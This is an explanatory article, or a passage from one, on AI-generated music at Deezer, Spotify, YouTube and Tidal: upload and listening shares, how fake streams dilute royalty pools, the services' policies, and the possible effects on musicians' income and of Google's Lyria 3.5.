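These figures come only from Deezer, which is much smaller than Spotify. In April 2026, Deezer was the only streaming service that tagged AI music and published the numbers, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). Distributors usually send a release to many services at once, so the others probably receive a similar amount of AI music. People could hear much more of it on some services than on others, because each service decides what to recommend.

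One clue about other services comes from the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from competitors in October 2026. Deezer found at least one fully AI-generated track in the libraries of 57% of them. In a separate Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% includes people with only one such track among hundreds, so they may have listened to very little AI music.

### Why uploads and listening differ so much

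Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' low share of listening to the company's policy of not recommending them. That must be part of the reason, but most new songs by unknown artists struggle to find an audience, however they were made. Deezer also believes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, which doesn't require anyone to hear the music.

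If AI tracks have 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI tracks makes up 0.3% of all streams. Some AI acts do find an audience, though. In 2025, a fake band called the Velvet Sundown drew enough streams to start a debate about transparency (Fortune, 2026).

### How fake streams take money from other artists

Streaming services typically put a share of their income into a pool and divide it according to how often people play each track. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

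$$\text{payment} = \text{pool} \times \frac{\text{the artist's streams}}{\text{all streams}}$$

Suppose a service has €100,000 to share out for a month with 10 million streams. A singer with 50,000 streams gets €500. Then a fraudster uses bots to add a million fake streams. The bots run on a few subscriptions and bring in almost no money, so the service now divides the same €100,000 by 11 million streams.

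| | No fraud | A million fake streams | The service catches 900,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams that count | 10 million | 11 million | 10.1 million |
| Payment per stream | 1 cent | 0.91 cents | 0.99 cents |
| The singer gets | €500 | €455 | €495 |
| The fraudster gets | €0 | €9,091 | €990 |

The singer earns 9% less despite having just as many listeners, and so does every other artist on the service. Real services use more complicated formulas, and Deezer has its own, but the basic problem is the same wherever artists share a fixed sum.

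Fraudsters faked streams long before AI could make songs, but generators help them avoid detection. A million sudden plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 1,000 plays for each of 1,000 songs might not. A fraudster once had to obtain those 1,000 recordings, and can now generate them for $80 at Google's API price. The US law firm Venable (2026) cites a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty this year to streaming fraud involving AI songs. Prosecutors had accused him in 2024 of using bots to collect more than $10 million in royalties.

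AI tracks still account for a minority of fraudulent streams on Deezer. The company classed 8% of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, that would be about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the fraudulent ones.

Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it finds before it divides the money, and it says AI music has a minimal effect on human artists' royalties on its service. If real listening to AI tracks is 0.3% of the total, the singer in the example would lose about €1.50 out of €500. This estimate excludes fraud that Deezer doesn't detect.

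### What Deezer, Spotify and YouTube do about it

Deezer bases its rules on how a track was made, while Spotify looks mainly at how uploaders behave and whether the artist is a real person. YouTube's rules on earnings concern repetitive and mass-produced material.

| | Recommendations | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Leaves out all tracks it detects as fully AI-generated | Pays for genuine streams |
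| Spotify | Leaves out spam and, by default, artists with AI-generated identities | Pays for genuine streams |
| YouTube | An AI label alone makes no difference | Pays nothing for repetitive or mass-produced content |

In July 2026 Deezer also decided to delete AI tracks that people use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage but not royalties, because those tracks earn none. Deezer plans to let users hide all AI music from their search results before the end of the year. It has left open whether to stop paying for AI tracks altogether.

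BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules* reports that Spotify pays according to listening, whatever tools the artist used. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose names and pictures appear to show a realistic person who doesn't exist. Spotify doesn't recommend music from these profiles unless, for example, the listener already follows such artists. The badge depends on the artist's identity rather than on how the music was made, so someone who releases Lyria songs under a real name and photograph could avoid it. A songwriter who uses an invented face could also get the badge without using AI for the music.

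The 50 million tracks that Spotify stopped recommending this year may not all be AI-generated. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, describes them as AI slop. Spotify itself called them "slop and spam", according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), and its spam filters also look for duplicates and artificially short tracks, which need not involve AI. Spotify deleted a further 75 million tracks, but it had already given that figure when it announced its spam policy in September 2025, so the number may be a year old. Neither figure can be compared with Deezer's 42 million.

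Given Spotify's August measures, The Next Web was too harsh when it wrote in September that Deezer had been fighting back against AI music and Spotify had not. Spotify does not, however, exclude a track just because AI made it.

YouTube's monetisation policy bars channels from earning money from "inauthentic content", which includes repetitive and mass-produced material. This rule would probably cover a channel with hundreds of near-identical generated tracks, but not a film-maker who uses one Lyria tune. YouTube also labels realistic AI videos. *YouTube Now Auto-Labels AI Videos*, a post on an AI company's blog, quotes YouTube as saying that the label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

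Despite these rules, some paying subscribers to YouTube Music, Google's streaming service, complained in January 2026 that AI tracks kept returning to their recommendations even after they had clicked "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube Music is getting flooded with AI slop* (2026). Google is unusual in both offering a music generator and running services that have to deal with the results.

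Houghton reports that Tidal, a smaller service, goes further than any of the three and pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks. This removes the incentive to commit fraud with tracks that Tidal recognises as AI, but it also means that amateurs earn nothing from generated songs that people enjoy.

### Who is most exposed?

The musicians most at risk from music generators are probably those who write library music (ready-made tracks that customers license for videos and broadcasts), jingles and background scores. Google recommends Lyria 3.5 for several of these purposes, and a video editor who needs 40 seconds of calm piano usually doesn't care who wrote it. Stars are probably less at risk because their fans want their songs, voices and concerts, which a generator can't supply.

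There is little direct evidence for this. *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026*, from the same company's blog, argues that YouTube's AI instrumentals give creators for free what the music library Epidemic Sound sells them. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no sales figures.

Music libraries still let customers hear the exact track before paying, and a library that owns its recordings can offer clearer rights than Google gives to Gemini users. These advantages may be worth the money to a large advertiser but not to a bakery with a small budget.

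Deezer's figures would not show composers losing such work, because a jingle made in Gemini may never reach a streaming service.

### What is known about musicians' income

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2024 forecast that put nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies such as GEMA, published the forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy. Deezer, which took part in the study, repeats the figure in its statements about AI.

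CISAC's forecast assumed that the law would not change and that generated music would grow rapidly, bringing in about 20% of streaming services' revenue and 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028. Deezer appears far from the 20% figure, since real listening to AI tracks there is probably below 1%. But Deezer deliberately holds that share down, and other services may not. The much higher figure for libraries fits the idea that background music is more exposed to competition from AI than songs by known artists. CISAC's members collect royalties and want AI companies to pay for licences, so they have an interest in publicising the danger.

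Deezer measured a minimal effect on royalties in 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it is only one service, and it takes unusually strong action against AI music. Spotify's annual payouts to the music industry grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*, so streaming income was growing before most of the AI tracks arrived. The total doesn't show how individual musicians' income changed, because it includes the labels' share and more artists may now be dividing it.

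### People who want these tools

Someone who can't play an instrument or afford a studio can now turn an idea into a finished song in seconds. Many users would otherwise have had no song, so a birthday song made in Gemini usually doesn't take work from a musician.

Professionals use AI too. Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day, in which artists disclose how they used AI on a song. The number of songs may be lower because one song can involve several uses, but the figure suggests that many artists are willing to disclose their use of AI.

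Believe and TuneCore are betting on these artists through their partnership with Google. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, told Music Business Worldwide in May that adopting generative AI "is going to enhance human creativity". Believe earns money from the music it distributes, so it benefits if its artists release more. The partnership gives artists access to Flow Music, which fits the idea of AI as a tool better than the Gemini app does because they can revise a song part by part.

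The public makes a similar distinction between using AI as a tool and having it create whole tracks. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 45% accepted that a favourite artist might use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a whole track with little human involvement. In the United States, 37% now consider AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points from a year earlier.

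### What musicians object to

In April 2024 more than 200 artists, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter from the Artist Rights Alliance, a US musicians' group. They accused large companies of training AI on their work without permission, with the aim of "replacing the work of human artists". They also warned that masses of generated music would dilute the royalty pool, which would be catastrophic for musicians who were barely making ends meet.

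Some artists reject the technology itself. The singer SZA has described herself as "at war" with AI, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Better royalties would not resolve that objection, although they might satisfy a musician who mainly wants to be paid when AI models are trained on their music.

The musicians suing Google also argue that it has "structural leverage" over them because it owns YouTube and the system that manages their rights there. A musician who distrusts Suno can ignore it, but leaving YouTube means giving up one of the main places where people find new music.

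In Deezer's survey, 69% of listeners agreed that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods. This figure reflects opinion, and most respondents have no special knowledge of what musicians earn.

### How much of this is due to Lyria?

These figures describe the market that Lyria 3.5 entered and don't measure the model's effect on it. Deezer's count had already reached 90,000 tracks a day in June, a month before Google released the model in Flow Music. Deezer gave the same number in October, after the Gemini release. Lyria 3.5 may have added little, or Deezer may not have updated the figure, since its two statements use almost the same words. Earlier versions of Lyria may have contributed to the growth, because free users could make full-length songs in Gemini by late May.

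In October Deezer named Suno, Udio and Riffusion among the generators whose music it can detect. Riffusion, now Flow Music, ran on its own model before it switched to Lyria, so its inclusion doesn't show that Deezer can detect Lyria's output.

Deezer says its software can identify which model made a track. If that works for Lyria, Deezer could publish the number of Lyria songs that reach its service. That count would miss songs that people send to friends, as well as the jingles and video soundtracks that compete most directly with working composers.
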